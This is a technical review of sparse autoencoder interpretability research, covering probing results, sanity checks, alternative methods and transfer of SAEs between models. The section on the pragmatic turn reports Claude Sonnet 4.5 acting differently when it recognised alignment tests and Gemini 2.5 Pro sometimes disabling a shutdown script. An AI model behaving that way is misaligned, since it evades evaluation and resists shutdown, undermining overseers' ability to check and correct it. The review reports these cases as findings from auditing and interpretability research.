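In March 2025, the same month Anthropic published its cross-layer transcoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Many of the same people had released Gemma Scope eight months earlier. The post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) explained the decision and reported an experiment in which ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built from SAE latents.

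The team wanted a practical test because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model is deceiving its users, SAEs should already make some useful task easier. So they looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about and where SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage.

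### Detecting harmful requests

The Google DeepMind team chose to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model complied, so a successful jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its safety training) did not change the label.

The team cared most about *out-of-distribution* performance, which is how well a detector works on kinds of prompts it wasn't trained on. A linear probe on the raw activation, or *dense probe*, can use every number in the vector, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents can pick up fewer of these differences. If those latents match concepts the model uses, the probe should keep working when the prompts change. The team expected dense probes to perform better on familiar prompts but thought SAE probes might do better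 on unfamiliar ones.

| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca | Harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that look toxic, an internal chat data set |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four | Two others |
| Instructions that make a harmful request innocuous | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |

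The harmless instructions make the task harder because a detector that relies only on alarming words will misclassify them. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones.

All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the value of latent $i$, a dense probe and a *k-sparse* probe compute the scores

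$$s_{\text{dense}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad s_{k\text{-sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + b,$$

where $S$ is a set of $k$ chosen latents. The team chose them in two ways, by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts and by a regression with an L1 penalty. The results were similar.

The dense probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing), was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

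Single latents from the original suite did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on several latents, with $k$ between 2 and 50, separated familiar prompts almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues report that this took about 20 latents in their summary, but five or more in their detailed results. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes did clearly worse than the dense probe, though the team had predicted the opposite for a good SAE.

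One reason is that the SAE loses information. For any probe direction $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}),$$

and the second term is the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. To see how much this matters, the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and measured how far they fell short of probes on $\mathbf{x}$.

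| Source of the reconstruction | Shortfall, training | Shortfall, test | Shortfall, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, as seems likely, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts. It would misrank about one pair of prompts in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the dense probe. The loss would be barely noticeable on familiar prompts.

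### Better training data closed half the gap

The suite might have been at fault rather than the method, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the instruction-tuned model were trained on that model's activations on general pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches worked about equally well. Resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probing data to the training mix.

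Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap overall, although the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some out-of-distribution tests. The half that closed came from a weakness in this particular suite, which a user could fix with a short training run. The other half remained in SAEs adapted to the purpose, on the same model and layer, which suggests that it comes more from the method than from a stale suite.

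This evidence comes from one layer and one task, and Smith and colleagues suspect their setup was noisy. The probing results also don't cover Matryoshka SAEs, which the team considered promising because they reduce feature absorption.

Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations for the remaining gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give poor sparse probes. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. The SAE may also have latents for accidental differences between the data sets, so that a sparse probe is as likely to choose those as the right ones. The team suspects a mixture of these explanations, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

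### Finding flaws in the data

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling the two data sets apart seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that the harmless set included questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. Other latents exposed differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these flaws before the final comparison.

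This clean-up also improved the dense probe, which would probably have learned the same accidental differences. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest, and Smith and colleagues think this method would have worked for them too.

An SAE trained on one model can be used to study data intended for another. Someone preparing data for a large new model could run the data through Gemma 2 and look at Gemma Scope's latents, because the aim is to understand the data rather than the new model. A suite can therefore remain useful for this purpose after its model is out of date.

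### Why the team changed direction

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening, but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on work by other groups:

- Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many data sets. SAE probes rarely won, and then only when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data.
- Wu and colleagues tested steering in a benchmark called AxBench, in which a judge model rates the steered text. SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines, and simply asking the model to include the concept worked much better than any method that changed its activations.
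- Farrell and colleagues had negative results when they used SAEs for *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues, however, got a small advantage from SAEs when detecting misuse of biology, by taking each latent's highest value in the prompt before training the classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique does not consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

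None of these results would be conclusive alone, since any one task might suit SAEs badly. The team was more worried that it struggled to find important tasks where SAEs beat simpler tools. Smith and colleagues argue that this should not be so difficult if SAEs were a big step forward. The clear successes were mostly in narrow cases, such as recognising whether a text is a regular expression.

The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably invested too much in them. The team expected to keep using SAEs, especially to investigate puzzling behaviour, but paused most work on understanding and improving them. It moved to topics including how fine-tuning changes a model and how to interpret models that reason at length before answering.

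Smith and colleagues also doubted transcoders and *crosscoders* (dictionaries trained on several layers or several models at once). They wrote that none of these was likely to be a "gamechanger" soon, and that they might never be. The team was therefore moving away from trained dictionaries as its main line of research, rather than replacing SAEs with their successors. The evidence for these wider doubts is weaker because the probing experiment tested only SAEs. Transcoders have other strengths, such as tracing circuits, that a test of detection would not measure.

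#### A second look at steering

The steering result has since become less clear. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that Wu and colleagues underrated SAEs because they relied on Gemma Scope's machine-written labels on Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled latents from the same suite using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They searched for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches in each case. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

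On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that AxBench had used as a reference, but not as well as prompting.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Wu and colleagues. Forum tags are simpler concepts than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting also scored higher on them. Choosing the 50 best matches shows that some latents in the suite steer well, but not that a user can find one for any concept. Still, people had judged these dictionaries partly by their labels, and a user can replace labels without retraining the dictionaries. Most of the forum runs took less than 24 hours on one machine with H100 chips.

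### Whether the experiment tested SAEs at all

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiment was weaker evidence about SAEs than the team thought. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, he argued, a probe on a few of its latents might still generalise no better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they do not, that is a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there was little reason to expect it to help. He does not count a linear probe used only to classify as an interpretability tool.

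Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs cannot, that counts against SAEs. He would have been happy if SAEs had done only slightly worse than probes, but the wide gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. He added that the other failed tasks and the known flaws of SAEs also changed his mind, and that his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

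Smith and colleagues partly concede the objection, writing that they are no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The dispute makes no difference to a researcher who only needs to detect harmful requests, because the probe works better, but it does affect what the result predicts about other tasks. If Marks is right, an SAE could do worse than a probe here and still be the best tool where nobody has the right labels.

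Marks described such a case, in which a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may also learn to use their gender. With an SAE, a researcher can read the latents that the classifier depends on and switch off the ones related to gender, without any data in which gender and profession vary separately. He considers this a fair test of SAEs because it uses a person's understanding of the latents.

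However, deleting gendered words from the text worked well on the same task. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but not the argument behind it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because a team that can afford interpretability research can usually afford to collect better data.

### Trained SAEs against random ones

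The probing results show that SAEs can lose to simpler tools. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) examines whether the usual tests can tell a properly trained SAE from a largely random one. Three of the researchers also built the sparse language model with a known dictionary. The team started with artificial data, generating vectors of 100 numbers as sums of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so it had exactly the right capacity.

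When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the result agrees with the test on the sparse language model, where the SAE also reconstructed activations well using the wrong features.

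Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real models and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only its threshold and its decoder direction can change.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

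These are averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents. Probing used the single best latent. The editing test measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
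| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The paper's summary states that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 in probing and 0.73 against 0.72 in editing. However, the two scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored close to the trained SAE in probing but much lower in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored close to it in editing but much lower in probing. An appendix reports 30 comparisons across three layers of two models. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Because each SAE had only three runs, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

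The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot about direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with the feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95 with the random start, which limits a latent's similarity to the feature to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and probing accuracy to 0.637. Dictionaries that could learn very little about direction therefore still score fairly well on these tests.

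Label scores also differed little between the versions. In an automated test where guessing scores 0.5, the latents of trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and those of the best baseline averaged 0.87. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, that SAEs trained on language models with random weights have latents about as interpretable as those of SAEs trained on real ones. Averages that count every latent equally can also mislead, as they did for skip transcoders. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a few uninterpretable latents reconstruct the whole activation, while the rest each respond to one particular pair of words.

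Korznikov and colleagues present their study as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. They did not test transcoders. Their results give users less reason to trust a suite based on its published scores, since a poor dictionary could score similarly.

#### The case for continuing

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes Google DeepMind's announcement as the turning point in opinion about SAEs and argues that the reaction was an overcorrection. agarriga takes the results with random models as evidence that automatic labelling is still bad, rather than a problem with SAEs themselves, and expects labelling to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. The post also argues that SAEs remain the best available attempt to find a model's concepts without knowing them in advance. It suggests several improvements, such as letting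 the SAE use information from earlier tokens when determining which latents are active.

The post presents these as promising ideas, not as results, and its author admits that SAEs did not help in their own research. Its most concrete point is that researchers can trace circuits even with an imperfect SAE if they add error nodes, as Anthropic does in its attribution graphs.

Researchers are also still releasing SAEs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after its decision to turn away from SAE research, and Lin and Chanin (2026) announced more SAEs on Neuronpedia alongside a new method from Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

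### The pragmatic turn

By the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had turned its decision about SAEs into a general approach. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why it gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, changing the prompt, probing and steering. It uses more complex tools only when those fail.

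The team cites its own 2024 SAE work as a warning. It had measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and it admits that it never knew what a better score meant for practical uses. It learned much more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

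The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted that vector from its activations while it worked. The rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

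In another case, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Methods that look inside the model took a lot of resources to use on such a large system, so the researchers read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they made the priority clear in the prompt, it always complied. An interpretability suite for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to compete with reading the model's reasoning, which requires no access to activations.

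Google DeepMind attributes its change of direction to changes in models as well as to disappointing methods. It says that newer models show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested, and that most existing tools struggle with large models that act over many steps.

Google DeepMind thinks a researcher who already has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily produce attribution graphs should use them as a standard tool. The simpler methods are meant to avoid the effort of training new dictionaries.

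### Approaches without dictionaries of activations

Researchers have also been developing methods that, unlike probes and steering vectors, don't depend on a known concept. This work has gone in two main directions.

#### Splitting up the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides a model's weights into parts instead of its activations. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the idea is that training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, so that is the natural place to look for them. The parts must add up to the original weights, and only a few of them should matter for any one input. A tiny matrix shows how this works:

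$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(2, 0)$, the output is $(6, 0)$ with or without the second part, so only the first part matters. For $(0, 2)$, only the second part matters. Because the parts add up to the model's real weights, this method doesn't introduce a separate network, such as a transcoder, whose mechanism could differ from the model's. Someone still has to work out what each part does, and training can still produce a poor split.

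The first version of the method needed too much compute and was very sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version. Its parts are rank-1 matrices, the simplest possible kind, like the two above, and it trains a function to estimate how much each part matters for a given input. It was better than the first version at finding the known mechanisms in toy models, and it could handle slightly larger models.

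*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which remained in use. The model is more than a hundred times smaller than Gemma 2 9B, for which Gemma Scope has a complete set of SAEs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a version intended to scale further, but for now parameter decomposition is not a practical alternative to a suite for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B.

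#### Describing activations in words

The other direction is to have a language model describe an activation directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. The oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. In one test, the researchers used it to extract a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it.

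Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tasks, including on kinds of input not in the training data. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a page about the same work, describes the approach as a non-mechanistic alternative to splitting activations into meaningful units. An oracle gives an answer but does not show how the model computed anything, so it competes with SAEs more than with attribution graphs.

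Later studies have found weaknesses in activation oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles are usually overconfident when they express their confidence in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. For instance, an activation may contain the concept of deception even if the oracle does not mention it.

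Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are closer to SAEs, but they compress an activation into a written description instead of a list of latents. One language model writes the description, and another tries to recover the activation from the text alone. If the recovery is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the activation's information. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

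Anthropic has run most of the tests so far. In audits of Claude models, the descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic also tested the method on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could use the descriptions did better than the baselines, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data. SAEs had seemed hardest to replace for this kind of open-ended search. Anthropic has released trained natural language autoencoders for several open models, so researchers can try them without training their own.

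## What a change of model does to a trained suite

When researchers move to a new model, how much of their old suite still works depends mostly on how the two models are related. A compressed copy or chat version of the old model usually represents information in the same way, while a model from a separate training run has its own way of representing it.

### Strangers and close relatives

An SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers in each residual-stream vector, can't run on Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584. An SAE can also fail on a model of the same width if the coordinates differ. The three-latent SAE from the first section has directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a threshold of 1.8. It rebuilt the activation $(1.3, 1.5)$ well with one latent. Suppose a second model stores the same information rotated by a quarter turn, as $(-1.5, 1.3)$. The encoder now computes −1.5, 1.3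 and $0.6 \times (-1.5) + 0.8 \times 1.3 = 0.14$. All three are below the threshold, so no latent is active and the SAE returns zero.

Layers don't correspond by number either. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B correlated best with those at layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. Models with different tokenizers also split the same text in different places, so a token in one may have no exact counterpart in the other.

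Most of these problems don't arise when the new model is an instruction-tuned or pruned version of the old one. Instruction tuning adjusts the base model's weights, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Width, layers and tokenizer usually stay the same, and neither process should rotate the coordinates. If tuning moves the activation in the example from $(1.3, 1.5)$ to $(1.25, 1.55)$, the third latent activates at 1.99, the other two stay inactive, and the SAE returns $(1.194, 1.592)$, which is still close to the new activation.

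### Fraction of variance unexplained

Most studies of transfer measure how well a dictionary rebuilds the new model's activations. The usual measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2},$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0. One that always returns the average has an FVU of 1, and a dictionary on the wrong model can do worse than that.

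A dictionary can have a low FVU and still lose important information. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the first always 10 or −10 and the second always 1 or −1, each averaging zero. A dictionary that reconstructs the first exactly and omits the second has an FVU of $1/(100 + 1)$, or about 0.01. If the second number records whether a request is harmful, the dictionary has lost the information a safety researcher wanted from it.

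### Pruned models

Developers prune a model to make it smaller and faster. *Magnitude pruning* removes the smallest weights. *Wanda* also factors in the typical size of each weight's inputs, so it keeps a small weight that multiplies large inputs.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, ran Google DeepMind's published SAEs on pruned versions of two Gemma models. Their table of results includes these:

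| Model | Weights removed | FVU | Active latents per token | Perplexity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
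| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their SAEs up to moderate levels of pruning, and they cite the Gemma 3 figure of 0.024 in support. That figure is much less impressive given the perplexity in the last column. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. At 34,020, the pruned Gemma 3 1B is no longer a useful language model, so the SAE is accurately reconstructing the activations of a broken model.

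Gemma 2 2B with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda is a better example. The model got only somewhat worse, and FVU rose from 0.267 to just 0.283. The unpruned model's perplexity of 410 is strangely high, though, which the researchers attribute to testing it on short passages.

The table also doesn't show that the Gemma 3 SAE is 24 times better than the Gemma 2 one. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 3, with 64 active latents per token, FVU was 0.367. They had normalised the activations first, which probably explains much of the difference. FVU is most useful for comparing the same dictionary before and after a change.

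*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) makes a more practical comparison, between existing SAEs and new ones trained on the pruned models. It covers GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with half their weights removed by Wanda. The existing SAEs did nearly as well as the new ones across a range of tests. On attention outputs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the existing SAE was slightly better at preserving the model's predictions, scoring 0.852 against 0.824. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the team trained the new SAEs, but it gives an owner of the old suite little reason to train a replacement.

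#### Do the latents survive?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether an SAE trained from scratch on the pruned model learns the same latents. They counted a latent as surviving if it and a latent in the new SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they pruned 30% of the weights with Wanda, 67% of latents survived in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents by this test.

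The researchers take the large gap as proof that they measured an effect of pruning. But they used a single seed to compare original and pruned models, so both SAEs apparently began training with the same random directions. Latents that moved only a little from this shared start would match even if they described nothing in either model.

The same problem could explain why rarely active latents survived much better than common ones in the study. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys general features and preserves specialised ones. But a rarely active latent also gets fewer training updates, so it would tend to stay closer to its starting direction. Repeating the comparison with different seeds for the two models would help separate these explanations.

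### From a base model to its chat version

Whether a suite still works after instruction tuning matters more to most users, because suites often cover base models while the public uses tuned ones. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained only on base models reconstruct the activations of the chat versions well.

The 2024 finding held for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, except on unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and many of which were at the marker that opens a text. It failed for the first generation of Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base model's. An SAE therefore may not transfer even to a tuned copy of the model it was trained on. When an SAE nearly transfers, repairing it takes little compute. Training the Mistral SAE on 5 million more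 tokens made it about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

Galichin and colleagues tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with SAEs at three depths in each. They changed the text first and the model second:

1. Moving from general text to chat text, still on the base model, raised FVU by about 5%.
2. Moving from the base model to the chat model, on the same chat text, added another 2 to 3%.

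More of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar text than from the altered model. The Qwen SAEs lost very little at either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones despite using only a quarter as many training tokens, so longer training might have widened the gap.

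#### Good reconstructions from different latents

The same study gives the best evidence that a dictionary can stay accurate while its labels go out of date. Galichin and colleagues ran base and chat models on the same text and selected the tokens where their activations differed most, about 13 to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the SAE still captured much of what was particular to the chat model.

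Each SAE has 100 active latents per token, and only about 18 to 67 of them were active in both models. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift* and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones. In both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found the 64 latents that activated most strongly on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five latents were on both lists. By changing the chat model's activations, they confirmed that the latents on its list affect whether it refuses.

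Some of this difference may come from the set-up. The base model has no chat format, so the researchers had to read its activations at a different kind of token. Dictionaries also contain many similar latents, and a small shift in an activation can switch one off and its near-duplicate on with little change in meaning. A user can't tell from FVU which of these has happened, so anyone who runs a base suite on a chat model should check the labels they plan to rely on against the chat model's own activations.

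#### Failure in the deepest layer

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of transfer in a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base version of Dream-7B and another on its instruction-tuned version, then inserted both into the tuned model and measured how much its loss rose.

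The two sets did almost equally well at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but the base SAE did worse at layer 27, the deepest. The gap there was much larger when the model wrote answers to instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's last layer lacks directions that the tuned model uses to follow instructions.

Galichin and colleagues would have missed a failure like this, because their deepest SAEs were only about three-quarters of the way through each model. A suite that covers every layer may therefore transfer well except near the output. But the evidence comes from one model of an unusual kind. Wang and colleagues also compared reconstructions and losses, so their result doesn't show whether the latents at the earlier layers kept their meanings.

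### From one model to another

#### Translating an existing SAE

Chen and colleagues found a way to move an SAE between models of different widths. They fitted two maps between a layer of a small model $A$ and a layer of a larger model $B$, using activations from the same text:

$$\mathbf{x}_A \approx \mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{x}_B + \mathbf{c}_D, \qquad \mathbf{x}_B \approx \mathbf{U}\,\mathbf{x}_A + \mathbf{c}_U.$$

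To use $A$'s SAE on $B$, one translates $B$'s activation down, runs the SAE, and translates the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are linear apart from a constant, the three steps collapse into one new SAE with the weights

$$\mathbf{W}'_{\mathrm{enc}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{D}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\mathrm{enc}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{c}_D + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{W}'_{\mathrm{dec}} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\mathrm{dec}} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{c}_U.$$

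The result runs on $B$ directly, but it is considerably worse than the original was on $A$.

| SAE moved | FVU, original / moved | Delta loss, original / moved |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 0.11 / 0.39 | 0.08 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.85 |

The difference in width between the models is part of the reason. All of the moved SAE's directions pass through the smaller model's space, so in the Gemma case they can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. The SAE can't capture anything the 9B model stores in the remaining dimensions.

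Some concepts transfer much better than others. Latents for sentence structure, such as one that is active at the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents for subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers saw a similar split with steering vectors that change the language of a model's answers. A vector transferred from Gemma 2 9B to 2B produced German in 79% of answers, compared with 81% for the smaller model's own vector. For Hungarian, the figures were 6% and 72%. A single average for the whole dictionary would hide differences this large.

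The moved SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, an SAE trained from it reached a high level of explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than one trained from random weights, even counting the small amount used to fit the maps. The old suite therefore lowers $k_a$, the resources needed to get a replacement. The saving doesn't account for collecting activations from the larger model, and Chen and colleagues measured it only on Pythia and GPT-2 models. The two models in each pair came from the same family and shared a tokenizer, so the method remains untested across families, such as between Gemma and Llama.

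#### One SAE for several models

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected models from different families through a shared 3,072-dimensional space. They gave each model two small linear adapters, one to translate its activations into the space and one to translate them back. They trained the space with four models, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, then froze it and added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its adapters.

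They trained one SAE with 32,768 latents in the shared space and used it on all five models. Its FVU was 0.106 on OLMo, which they had not used to train the SAE, and 0.132 to 0.145 on the other four. When two models read the same text, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same in both. This overlap is better evidence of shared meaning than a low FVU, although the researchers chose their example latents for high agreement.

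The shared SAE raised prediction loss by 0.189 to 0.398, compared with 0.061 to 0.128 for separate SAEs trained for each model with the same settings. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94 to 99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness, but they measure from a baseline that sets the activation to zero, which makes almost any dictionary look good.

OLMo had both the lowest FVU and the largest rise in loss. Its activations are wider than the shared space, so translation removes some of their information before the SAE receives them. FVU in the shared space doesn't count this missing information.

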